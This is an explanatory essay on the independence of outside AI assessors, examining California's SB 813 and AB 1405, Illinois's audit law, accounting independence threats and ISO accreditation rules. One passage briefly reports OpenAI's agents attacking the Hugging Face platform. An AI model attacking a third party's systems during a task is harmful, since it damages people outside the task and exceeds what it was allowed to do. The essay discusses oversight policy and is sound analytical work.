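# Can one organization both do safety research and certify AI developers?

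## The roles at issue and how they can conflict

Developers, the companies that build advanced AI models, test those models for dangers themselves and also bring in outside organizations to test them. An assessor is an outside organization that judges a developer's models or practices for others to rely on. The most experienced of these organizations also tend to publish research on AI risk, attack models at a developer's request to find weak points, and suggest fixes. Some receive money, computing credits or early access from the companies whose models they examine. It is an open question whether one organization can do all of this and still give a verdict that outsiders should trust.

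The question became practical in 2026, when American states began to write outside assessors into law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on September 9. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are auditors that the state designates as expert in assessing AI risks. The other bill, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. California does not require any developer to hire an IVO. But Illinois will require developers of the most advanced models to commission independent audits and publish summaries from January 2028 if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

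Few organizations have done anything like those audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) described the private side of the field as a small number of specialized evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had already reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR and Apollo Research had also run pilot projects with developers that gave them deeper access than the public gets. The paper describes evaluators as dependent on the developers' goodwill. Staff of METR and Apollo Research co-wrote it, so it is partly the field's account of its own position.

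### Five kinds of work

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, uses "third-party assessment" broadly in its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), covering a range of arrangements in which outsiders evaluate, audit or verify AI systems. Conflicts between these roles are easier to see by comparing what an organization delivers in each role and who then relies on it.

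Published research produces a finding or a method that anyone can read. Other researchers and policymakers rely on it, but they can also check it, repeat the work and dispute it in public. Researchers choose their own subjects, so readers can't conclude anything about a developer from the fact that researchers haven't written about it.

Red-teaming means testing a model or its safeguards by acting as an attacker or misuser. When a developer commissions it, the testers produce a list of failures that the developer's own engineers rely on. Brundage and colleagues compare it with penetration testing, in which security specialists break into a client's computer systems by chaining small weaknesses and then work with the client to close them. A long list of failures is a good result, but a short one is weak evidence that the system is safe, because the system may behave worse than anything the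 testers found.

Advisory work, which accreditation standards call consultancy, helps a client improve its product or practices. An adviser might tell a developer how to rebuild a filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens, or draft part of the developer's safety policy. The client relies on the advice but can ignore it.

Assurance has different readers. It gives third parties, such as investors, insurers, customers and regulators, a conclusion they can rely on when they cannot see the evidence behind it. An auditor's opinion on a company's accounts is one example. How far readers can rely on the conclusion depends on how deeply the assessor looked, and Brundage and colleagues propose four levels to make this explicit. At the lower levels, the assessor takes much of the company's information on trust. At the highest, the assessor could rule out deception on any matter of substance.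 Brundage and colleagues judge the top two levels unfeasible for now.

Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product, system or organization meets stated requirements. Proposals differ on what an AI certificate should cover. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that each finding should apply only to a particular version of a system, in stated uses and conditions, and never to a developer or a family of models in general. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organization, including its security and decision-making, because they think risk arises from all of it. An assessor who follows their advice will need a wider and longer relationship with the developer, which makes the conflicts below harder to avoid.

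One engagement can yield several of these products at once, sometimes unintentionally. Suppose a research group spends two weeks attacking a model before release and sends the developer a list of failures. The developer fixes some of them and mentions the group in its system card, the public document that describes a new model's properties and risks. Readers may well take the mention as a sign that outsiders found the model safe, though the group never concluded that and may not have had the access to do so. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often omit the methods of outside tests and sometimes do not name the testers, so readers have little way to tell commissioned red-teaming from assurance.

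Accreditation sits above all five roles. It is formal recognition by a higher body that an assessor is competent and impartial. Kalkar and colleagues assign this to a "designation and oversight body", which decides who qualifies as an IVO and checks that they continue to qualify. In California, the Government Operations Agency will designate these organizations. This is closer to accreditation than certification because the state is judging assessors and not AI systems, although press reports such as TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) use the word "certify". Brundage and colleagues would like an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines the firms that audit American public companies. Any such body still has to decide which of an assessor's outside ties to tolerate.

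### First, second and third parties

Laws and companies promise "third-party" assessment, but the term has at least two meanings and does not by itself establish independence. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out an audit convention in which a first-party audit is one that a company conducts on its own products. A second-party audit comes from the other party to a contract, such as a city that buys facial recognition software and checks it for bias or hires someone to do so. A third-party audit comes from an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically for the audit, usually working to standards fixed in advance. The paper's example is Business for Social Responsibility, a nonprofit that Facebook itself engaged in 2018 to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar.

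Writers on AI testing often define first, second and third parties differently. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, describes a spectrum from first-party (in-house) through second-party (contracted) to third-party (independent) evaluation. An evaluator under contract to the developer is a second party in this usage but could be a third party under the audit convention.

Raji and colleagues also distinguish internal oversight, by people with an employment or contractual tie to the audited organization, from external oversight, by people with neither. A consultant hired by the company may count as a third party without being external. They warn that a company can distort a hired consultant's work if it controls how the results are released, and cite the reporting of an audit of HireVue, a maker of hiring software. They advise examining the actual arrangements rather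 than relying on the labels.

For AI, those arrangements mostly favour the developer. Kalkar and colleagues point out that outside evaluations usually happen because a developer either invites them or commissions and pays for them, and that the developer controls the terms in both cases. An unpaid evaluator can still face limits on access and publication, so taking no fee is not enough to make an assessor independent.

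### Five threats to independence

An assessor is independent if it has no ties that could sway its judgement, or that a reasonable outsider would think could sway it. Accountants have long classified such ties. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, which publishes a code of ethics with independence standards (IESBA, 2023), groups them under five threats. IFAC's *Exploring the IESBA Code* (2022) lists these as self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. All five apply to AI with little adjustment.

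Self-interest is the threat that a financial or other interest will inappropriately influence a judgement. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 in free computing credits, according to TNW. An organization that expects to need such credits again has a reason to stay on good terms with the supplier. This creates a self-interest threat whether or not the credits influenced METR's report.

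Self-review is the risk that an assessor judges its own earlier work or advice too kindly. In accounting, the definition also covers work by anyone else in the same firm, according to *Threats to Ethical Behaviour*, Acowtancy's teaching page for accountancy students. Suppose one team at an evaluation group helps a developer design its pathogen filter, and another team later has to judge whether the filter is good enough. A harsh verdict would embarrass colleagues and might expose the group to blame. The standard case outside AI is Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had done so much consulting for Enron that it was in a position to audit work it had helped design. Brundage and colleagues put the fees at $27 million for consulting and $25 million for the audit.

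An advocacy threat is the risk that someone will promote a client's position so strongly that they lose objectivity. For example, an evaluation group might help a developer persuade legislators that the developer's safety policy is sound, then audit its compliance with that policy a year later. An adverse finding would contradict what the group had told the legislators.

Familiarity from a long or close relationship can make an assessor too sympathetic to the people under examination or too ready to accept their work. Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding outside evaluators in their labs with "employee-like" privileges. Working alongside a developer's staff for months will give evaluators better information, but they will probably also form friendships. Careers create the same kind of tie. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier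 AI Auditing*, heads AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, and previously led policy research at OpenAI, as MINT Research notes. Such a background is common in a young field and is not evidence of partiality. Brundage and colleagues recommend a minimum waiting period, called a cooling-off period, for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction.

Intimidation is the threat that real or perceived pressure will deter an assessor from acting objectively. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. This pressure can exist even if the developer threatens nobody. If an evaluator's next project depends on early access to the next model, its staff know that they would lose the project without that access.

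That last case is also a self-interest threat. Under the code, one circumstance can create several threats, as Dhillon explains in a textbook chapter on the Australian version. A threat does not by itself disqualify an accountant. The accountant must ask whether a "reasonable and informed third party" would consider the threat to be at an acceptable level and, if not, must reduce it or give up the work. This test is hard to apply to AI because nobody has yet settled what an informed outsider would accept from an assessor of AI developers.

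### Independence in fact and in appearance

The accountants' code requires independence both in fact and in appearance. Independence in fact, which the code calls independence of mind, means that outside influences do not compromise the assessor's judgement. Independence in appearance means that no circumstances would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to conclude that the assessor's judgement had been compromised. An assessor can have one without the other. An evaluator paid by a developer may still reach the right conclusion, and an evaluator with no financial ties may be lenient towards a company where they hope to work.

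The appearance of independence matters more in assurance than in research. In research it is largely a matter of public relations, because a reader who distrusts the author can examine the method and the data. People who rely on an audit opinion can see who paid the auditor and what else the auditor sells, but they cannot see the auditor's state of mind and usually cannot see the evidence. If the visible facts give them good reason for doubt, even a correct opinion is of little use to them.

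An evaluator can also be biased without being dishonest. Someone testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack must decide how many approaches to try, how hard to coax the model, whether an ambiguous answer counts as help, and when to stop. Brundage and colleagues report that the criteria for passing or failing such tests are often implicit, and that the time allowed rarely exceeds a few weeks. An evaluator who wants the developer to invite them back might stop a day early, or read the ambiguous answer charitably, without noticing the motive. Their report could then be too favourable even if every sentence in it is true.

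Penalties for fraud deter people from knowingly skewing a result, but they do much less about bias in people who sincerely believe they are being fair. Rules on conflicts of interest are therefore based on an assessor's circumstances and don't require proof of bad intent. For the same reason, a well-deserved reputation for honesty, which several AI evaluation groups have, resolves only part of the concern.

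### Three positions

Combining the roles could have advantages. The people who invent the tests often know best how those tests fail, and working closely with developers teaches assessors where to look for problems. Experts are also few enough that strictly separating the roles might leave some audits to people who do not understand what they are auditing.

There are three main views on what to do. The first is that the roles should be separate, so that a body that gives verdicts on developers does not also advise them or do research with them. The second is that one body can do both with safeguards such as disclosure, cooling-off periods, and separation between its assessors and the rest of the organization. The third is that the main problem is the developer's power to choose and pay its own assessor, and that someone else should do one or both.

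## What California's law requires of an assessor

California still lets developers choose and pay their own assessors. The two laws that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 are meant to protect the assessor's judgement, mainly by setting conditions on how a developer may pay, limiting the developer's control over the assessor, and banning assessors from auditing their own work. A state agency will write much of the detail by 2028. Neither law leads to a certificate that a model or a company is safe.

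### How an organization becomes an IVO

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a page from a legislation-tracking service, gives the full final text of the IVO law. An "AI auditor" can be an individual, business, university or nonprofit that carries out covered audits for someone else. A covered AI audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. To become an IVO, an AI auditor must satisfy the Government Operations Agency that it has "demonstrated expertise" in assessing risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so.

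These definitions combine two different jobs. An audit of controls checks whether a company did what the law or its own policy required, such as running the tests described in the safety framework that California already requires large developers to publish. A risk assessment estimates what the model can do and how much harm could follow. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a page that collects the bill's versions and the legislature's analyses, Anthropic drew much the same distinction when it wrote in support of the bill. It described AI audits as checks on internal controls, and IVOs as having the expertise to assess the advanced models themselves.

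It is unclear whether an organization that only tests models could qualify as an IVO. Every IVO must be an AI auditor, which by definition conducts covered audits, but a later clause lets an IVO register without auditing compliance with state law. The agency will have to resolve this, because groups such as METR mostly test models.

By January 1, 2028, the agency must write the application requirements, the criteria for designation, and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. SB 813 sets no date for designating the first IVO, so the rules could be complete by that deadline without any IVO having been designated. Applicants will have to submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether an applicant can assess the risks of a system "in operation", has enough technical experts,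 manages its conflicts of interest, and is independent of the party it assesses. Because the agency only has to consider these things, it has a good deal of freedom over how strict to be.

SB 813 is more definite about payment. An IVO may accept "reasonable market rates" from the party it assesses, but it may not accept terms that make the payment or its amount depend on the result. A developer could pay an IVO $300,000 for an assessment, but could not promise a bonus for a favourable one or hold back half the fee after a bad one. The IVO would still know that the developer could hire someone else the following year. The market rate may also be hard to establish while so few organizations do this work.

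To count as independent, an IVO must have no "operational or management dependence" on the assessed party or its affiliates, and must otherwise be free from that party's control in reaching conclusions or making recommendations. Contracts and conflict-of-interest policies can help show this. SB 813 does not define operational dependence. An evaluator that cannot do its work without early access to a developer's next model fairly clearly depends on that developer, and Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators generally rely on developers' goodwill. A broad reading would rule out most of the experienced applicants, so the agency will probably choose a narrower one, perhaps limited to shared staff, shared premises or a common board.

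In its procedures for suspending or ending a designation, the agency must take account of six kinds of failure:

- failing to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentation in an application, audit report or required disclosure
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- lapses in cybersecurity
- conduct that "reasonably calls into question" the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence

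The last of these is close to the accountants' test of independence in appearance. It would let the agency act when a reasonable observer would doubt the assessor's independence, without proof that a conflict had changed a finding.

An IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. The report must summarize its standards and methods and describe any changes in its governance policies or funding sources that bear on conflicts of interest or independence. Because the IVO has to report only changes in funding, whether the public learns its original sources depends on what the agency asks applicants to disclose and how much of that it publishes. IVOs may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction. SB 813 does not require them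 to report their findings from any assessment.

Developers will help write the criteria. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and it must consider standards and best practices that developers have published. The practical case for including developers is that they know how their systems work, and the presence of rivals may stop any one company from dominating. But the companies that IVOs will assess will also help decide what makes an IVO independent.

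### Why this is not certification of developers

Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, called the framework voluntary and said it takes effect on January 1. Under the law's text, nobody has to engage an IVO or undergo a covered audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system in California. Failing to meet a standard identified under the law does not by itself create liability. The state does not recommend or endorse any AI system or model, and the agency must say so prominently on its website.

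An audit can still matter if someone sues over harm from an AI system. The fact that an auditor examined the system under a standard identified by the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A developer could offer a favourable audit as evidence of care, and the injured person's lawyers could reply that the auditor saw too little or examined the wrong thing. According to CalMatters, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that the clause gives weight in lawsuits to standards nobody has yet defined and could make voluntary audits "a de facto expectation". The clause covers only audits that have taken place, but a lawyer might well ask a jury why a developer never had one.

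SB 813 does not certify developers in the ordinary sense, because no step in the process ends with a formal statement that the developer meets the state's requirements. A company could still truthfully advertise that a state-designated organization had assessed its model. Many readers would take that as state approval, and the main protection against this misunderstanding is a disclaimer on an agency's website.

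California has set up rules for auditors before requiring any audits. A July 2026 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813* (2026), explains why. The committee listed earlier bills that had contained independent audit requirements for frontier models, companion chatbots or automated decisions, none of which had become law with the requirement intact. Business groups had argued that the auditing field was "virtually non-existent" and had no framework for governing its members' conduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit, what standards they must meet, and how independent they must be.

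### AB 1405 and the registry

AB 1405 sets rules of conduct for auditors, whether or not they are IVOs (final text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The Government Operations Agency must open a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit, even a voluntary one, without registering. If a developer wants an outsider to confirm that it follows the safety framework California law requires it to publish, it will very likely have to use a registered auditor.

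Registration is easier to obtain than designation as an IVO. An auditor supplies its name and contact details, the California laws it audits under, any accreditations it holds, a description of up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies and the basis for its claims of accuracy. The agency then issues a number, which the auditor must show in its advertising. AB 1405 does not require the agency to check an auditor's competence before registering it. Registration resembles a listing with duties attached, and the agency must disclose that registration is not an endorsement.

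Those duties are stricter than anything in SB 813. An auditor must turn down a covered audit if it has any financial, business, employment or other tie that could reasonably be expected to compromise its independence or objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such a tie. An auditor also may not evaluate its own work, including any "system, process, control, assessment, or other subject matter" that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company under audit. This rule binds the registered auditor, which may be a whole corporation, so a firm probably cannot comply by giving the audit to staff who had no part in the earlier work.

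The employment rules apply to individuals. While taking part in an audit, a person may not seek, solicit, negotiate for or accept a job with the company under audit. A firm may not assign someone to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, they worked for that company in a position with material responsibility for, or participation in, the matter under audit. A former member of a developer's biosecurity team would therefore have to wait a year after leaving to audit its biological safeguards, while a former payroll manager would not have to wait.

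The auditor delivers its report to the company that hired it. The report must set out the audit's scope and results, the evidence for them, whether the company has followed its own safety protocols within that scope, and what the auditor could not examine or obtain. Disclosing these limitations should make it harder to pass off a shallow audit as thorough. But AB 1405 does not require the company or the auditor to publish the report or send it to the state, so investors and the public may never see the limitations. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years.

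Licensed accountants must register like other assessors, but they count as meeting the independence and reporting rules if they comply with California's accountancy law and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' code of conduct and standards for attestation (formally checking another party's claims). Two firms auditing similar developers could therefore work under different independence rules. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken AB 1405, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. The exception for accountants makes some sense, since they already answer to a licensing board that can discipline them and AI evaluators do not. It also gives the large accounting firms an established route into the market, while evaluators have to wait for the agency to explain a new law.

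For everyone else, enforcement starts with a complaint, which anyone may file through the agency's website. Auditors may not retaliate against employees who report misconduct. The agency may investigate, remove a violator from the registry after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem, and refer the case to the Attorney General. The agency estimated that running the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

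### Four activities under the two laws

No court or agency has interpreted either law yet, so the wording is the only guide to how the laws would apply to an organization that does several kinds of work.

California's law allows an assessor to publish research. SB 813 names academic institutions among possible auditors, so its drafters evidently expected researchers to apply. AB 1405's conflict rules take effect only when someone conducts a covered audit, and a paper that a group writes on its own initiative is not an audit on anyone's behalf. The law is less clear about joint research. A paper written with a developer's staff, on the developer's unreleased models, creates a relationship that might reasonably be expected to impair objectivity, and the law gives no standard for deciding when it does. If a group builds a private test suite for a developer, which then adopts it as one of its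 controls, AB 1405 bars the group from auditing that control. A public test that the developer later adopts is probably not work done "for the auditee".

Both laws also allow paid red-teaming, but it can disqualify the red team from a later audit. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to have outsiders attack each new model before release, and an evaluation group does the work. AB 1405 forbids that group from later auditing whether the testing was adequate, because it would be judging its own assessment. If the audit covers something unrelated, such as how the company protects its models from theft, the rule against self-review does not apply, and the fee is the only possible conflict. AB 1405 protects reasonable pay for the covered audit itself but does not mention other income from the same client, so a large red-teaming contract would be judged by the general test of whether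 it could be expected to impair independence. SB 813 leaves the matter to the agency.

Neither law settles whether an assessor may accept free computing credits. SB 813 permits "payment" at market rates, which does not describe a gift well. But an assessor needs computing power to test a model, and the agency could reasonably treat credits spent on the assessment as part of the cost of access, much as an auditor works in a client's offices without paying rent. Credits that the assessor spends on its own research look more like a donation. Under AB 1405, the answer would depend on whether the credits could be expected to affect the assessor's objectivity, and that surely depends on their size relative to its budget. Credits on the scale of those OpenAI gave METR might be minor for a large accounting firm but substantial for a small nonprofit. AB 1405 allows the agency to issue further professional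 standards on independence, and credits would be an obvious subject for one.

AB 1405 is strictest about advising on safeguards. An organization that designs a developer's filter against questions about pathogens cannot then conduct a covered audit of that filter, though one that only makes a few comments in a meeting has probably not "materially designed" anything. Much ordinary practice falls between these cases. For example, if an evaluator recommends a particular threshold for blocking a request and the developer adopts it, a lawyer could argue either way about whether the evaluator materially designed the filter.

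AB 1405 also requires auditors to give advice. For each deficiency, the report must describe, "if appropriate", measures that the auditor thinks would reasonably address it. The developer may follow the suggestion, and the same auditor may return a year later to see whether it worked. Describing a remedy presumably does not count as designing one, because otherwise no auditor could return after a critical report. But a returning auditor may still be tempted to approve its own recommendation, which is the temptation the ban on self-review exists to prevent.

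SB 813 contains no such ban. Its test is whether an IVO identifies and manages conflicts of interest, and the agency will decide how that test applies to advising developers. The difference matters if an IVO assesses a model's dangers without auditing the developer's compliance with state law, because AB 1405 may not cover that work at all. The same organization could then help a developer build a safeguard and later judge how well it contains the risk, unless the agency's criteria prevent this. The agency must align its criteria with existing auditing standards where practicable, which gives it a basis for adding a ban.

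### What legislators removed

According to CalMatters, SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records, and its author replaced the whole text on March 26. The new version would have let the Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications and withdraw certification from those that fell short. If a certified model injured someone, the developer would have had an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the facts alleged are true, unless the developer had committed intentional misconduct.

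An amendment of May 1, 2025 weakened this to a rebuttable presumption. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but the injured person could have overcome that assumption with evidence. The draft of January 5, 2026 removed the presumption and renamed the certifying bodies IVOs. On June 16 legislators replaced certification with two tiers of standards, to be written by a new state commission. One tier was for minimum compliance with the law, and the other was for systems that substantially exceed it. By late August legislators had dropped the commission and both tiers. The Assembly passed what remained on August 30 by 67 to 6, and the Senate agreed by 37 to 0.

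The loss of the presumption reduces the pressure on an assessor, because a developer has strong reason to seek a lenient assessor and resent a strict one when a favourable verdict can help defeat a lawsuit. The loss also reduces the reward for being assessed, so the developers who volunteer may be mostly those who expect to do well.

Until June 2026, drafts of the law tested an applicant's independence from "the artificial intelligence industry". They would have required the certifying body to audit its own board composition and funding sources every year, and let the state revoke a designation if a material change compromised that independence. The criterion in the final law covers only independence from the party being assessed and its affiliates. An organization that receives most of its money from one developer could therefore meet it when assessing a competitor. Such an assessor might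 be too harsh on the competitor, or generally sympathetic to the industry that funds it.

An amendment of August 24 defined an IVO as having no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the party it assessed. On August 26 legislators moved the clause from the definition to the list of criteria, removed the word "financial", and allowed IVOs to accept payment at market rates. Read strictly, the August 24 wording might have excluded any assessor that relied on fees from the developers it examined, forcing almost every IVO to find other funding. The final version permits financial dependence but requires the IVO to keep that dependence from affecting its judgement.

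AB 1405 lost part of its cooling-off rules. According to CalMatters, until August 2026 the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. Now the ban ends when the person stops taking part in the audit, so an auditor could sign a report and start negotiating a job with the developer days later. Anyone who hoped for such a job would have a reason to be lenient throughout the audit. The earlier bill also barred auditors from auditing any company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final text narrows that rule so that it depends on the person's former duties.

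Other late amendments made AB 1405 stronger. They added an explicit ban on auditing one's own work and a general bar on business and other relationships. The earlier text had prohibited only a financial interest in the auditee other than payment for the audit. It had also applied only to audits required by state statute, and no California statute required one, so it would have covered almost no audits.

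### Illinois, Congress, Europe and Anthropic

Illinois, by contrast, will require annual compliance audits of large developers from January 2028, and a developer that newly qualifies as large will have 90 days before the duty applies (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to StateScoop. In July 2026, DLA Piper (2026) described it as the only AI law in the United States that requires such audits. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement in its RAISE Act, but it was dropped in later negotiations, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

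Illinois bars a developer from retaining an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from conditioning payment on the results, according to Latham & Watkins in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The financial-interest ban is easier to apply than California's rule in AB 1405 because it does not depend on anyone's view of what might impair objectivity. It is probably also narrower, since a "financial interest" in a company most naturally means shares or a similar stake, and an auditor that had earned large advisory fees from a developer might have none.

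Illinois relies more on disclosure. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's survey of other states' bills, the audit report must list the people involved, their conflicts of interest and the auditor's procedures for managing those conflicts. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report as well as the summary, so outsiders will be able to see some of what a California auditor could deliver in private. However, DLA Piper found no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the unredacted report.

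The two states' laws may work together. Illinois requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence" in the safety of advanced models, and an IVO designation would be convenient evidence of that. California's agency must try to avoid duplication by accepting audits prepared for substantially similar requirements. Many of the first customers of California's voluntary scheme could be companies that need an audit for Illinois.

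The Great American AI Act would create a federal version of the IVO. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it as a discussion draft in June 2026, and it was still a draft when DLA Piper described it in July. Like California's law, it leaves the content of the conflict-of-interest rules to an agency. That agency, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would also license IVOs, receive their findings, and suspend or revoke the licences of those that broke the rules. Large developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The IVO would judge both whether a developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the developer had followed it. This requires more judgement than the compliance audit in Illinois, so it leaves more room for unconscious bias.

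Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary text published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for qualified evaluators and fail to find any. The second exemption accounts for the shortage of experts, but it may also weaken the incentive to search hard.

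In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers like itself to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would read the unredacted version of the developer's latest risk report, question the developer's staff, and publish a review stating where it disagreed. The developer could generally restrict what the evaluator published only to protect confidential information. Neither California law gives assessors this right to publish. Anthropic would also have evaluators certify their independence, which might involve disclosing funding, shareholdings, board seats and employment. It also suggested cooling-off periods and a common industry fund as safeguards.

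Its definition of independence is looser than these safeguards might suggest. The evaluator must have no financial interest in the developer and no major conflicts "with respect to the individuals involved in conducting the review". The conflict test covers the reviewers but not their organization. Under this wording, an evaluation group whose advisory staff had designed one of Anthropic's safeguards could review that safeguard, as long as the reviewers had taken no part in the design. AB 1405 would probably bar the whole group from conducting a covered audit of that safeguard.

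## The case for separating assessment from research and advice

Under Anthropic's proposal, an evaluation group could review a safeguard that its own colleagues had designed. Supporters of separation want one body to assess developers and other bodies to do research and give advice. They think outsiders should not rely on a review of colleagues' work, however honest the reviewers are.

An assessor that advised on a safeguard has its own reputation at stake when it judges that safeguard, and a failing verdict might also end a profitable relationship. The hope of future advisory work can sway even an assessor that has never advised the developer. Commercial interest can also make an assessor too harsh, because one that also sells fixes gains from finding problems.

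Disclosing a fee for advice only partly helps, because outsiders cannot tell whether the fee affected the report. The same disclosure could accompany a 5% chance that the fee changed the verdict, which a reader might reasonably ignore, or a 50% chance, which would make the verdict nearly worthless.

Advocates of separation therefore want a rule based on whether an assessor has ties to the developer, which outsiders can check. The rule will disqualify some assessors who would have been fair. Advocates accept this because losing a contract does less harm than a false verdict, which may expose the people who rely on it to a dangerous model.

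### The standards that assessors work under

Other industries turned this argument into detailed rules long ago. Two international standards organizations, ISO and IEC, jointly publish requirements for bodies that test, inspect and certify, and national accreditation bodies check applicants against them. Five of these standards are relevant here, and two of them concern management systems, meaning the policies, procedures and responsibilities an organization uses to control something such as quality or information security.

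| Standard | Whom it governs | What the client receives |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025:2017 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Test results |
| ISO/IEC 17020:2026 | Inspection bodies | A judgement on whether an item meets requirements |
| ISO/IEC 17065:2012 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | A certificate for the product, process or service |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 | Certifiers of management systems | A certificate for the organization's system |
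| ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | Certifiers of AI management systems, in addition to 17021-1 | A certificate for the organization's AI management system |

A new version of the inspection standard came out on March 27, 2026, and accredited bodies have three years to move to it, according to *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, a guide from UKAS, Britain's accreditation body. The product certification standard (ISO, 2012) is also due for replacement. The German standards institute, DIN (2026), took public comments on the final draft of the new version until October 28.

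### The ban on consultancy

ISO/IEC 17021-1 has the strictest rule. Clause 3.3 defines management-system consultancy as taking part in establishing, implementing or maintaining a management system. Guidance from Italy's accreditation body, ACCREDIA (2016), gives the examples of drawing up manuals or procedures and providing specific advice, instructions or solutions.

Clause 5.2.5 forbids a certifier from offering or providing such consultancy. The ban also covers the rest of its legal entity and any entity under its organizational control, according to the clause text in NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form that India's accreditation board uses to examine certifiers. A firm that put its advisers in a separate department with separate managers would still break the rule. Nor could it advise one company and certify an unrelated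 one, because the ban is not limited to the certifier's own clients. Guidance by ACCREDIA (2019) names the risks behind the clause as "own interest" and "self-assessment", which accountants call the threats of self-interest and self-review.

Where the help came from a related body, from a person's earlier work, or in the form of an internal audit, the threat can fade with time. Three clauses recognize a wait of at least two years as a way to reduce it:

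- After carrying out internal audits of a management system, a certifier waits before certifying that system (5.2.6).
- After a body related to the certifier finishes advising a client, the certifier waits before certifying the client's system (5.2.7).
- After a person finishes advising a client, the certifier waits before using that person in the client's audit (5.2.10).

Waiting does not always help. Under clause 5.2.3, for example, a certifier must refuse to certify its own wholly owned subsidiary. Other clauses stop certifiers from getting around the ban. A certifier may not outsource audits to a consultancy (5.2.8), or suggest that certification would be easier, faster or cheaper for clients who hire a particular consultancy (5.2.9). Otherwise it could send clients to a friendly firm and benefit from the advice without employing any advisers.

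Even in a mature field, it is hard to keep auditing separate from consulting. *Question 33.1 Impartiality*, a query published by European Accreditation, an association of accreditation bodies, reports that many certifiers in one country use freelance auditors, most of whom also work as consultants. Another query concerned auditors who own one-person consultancies. The enquirer thought that if a certifier contracted with such a firm, the firm became a related body and the two-year wait applied to its clients, but that this would not happen if the certifier contracted with the same person as an individual. AI audits would raise this problem too, because Brundage and colleagues expect them to depend on specialist subcontractors for some time.

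### How the ban applies to AI

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) adds rules for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. This certification covers how a company manages its AI and does not establish that any particular model is safe. But the ISO/IEC 42006 rules on conflicts of interest are the closest existing precedent for assessors of AI developers.

Clause 5.2.2.1 bars certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. Clause 5.2.2.2 gives examples of what they may do. Their staff can teach courses open to the public, as long as they provide only generic, publicly available information, but not in-house courses for one client. They can also do preliminary work if its only purpose is to settle the audit's scope and find out whether the client is ready to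 be audited.

Clause 5.2.2.3 bars certification bodies from giving company-specific advice as a consultancy service, or recommending specific solutions for a client's AI management system, AI systems or AI products. It also bars them from carrying out the client's internal audits, even under a different name such as "inspection" or "assessment". According to the NABCB text, a note to the clause lets auditors point out opportunities for improvement that become evident during an audit, as long as they don't recommend specific solutions.

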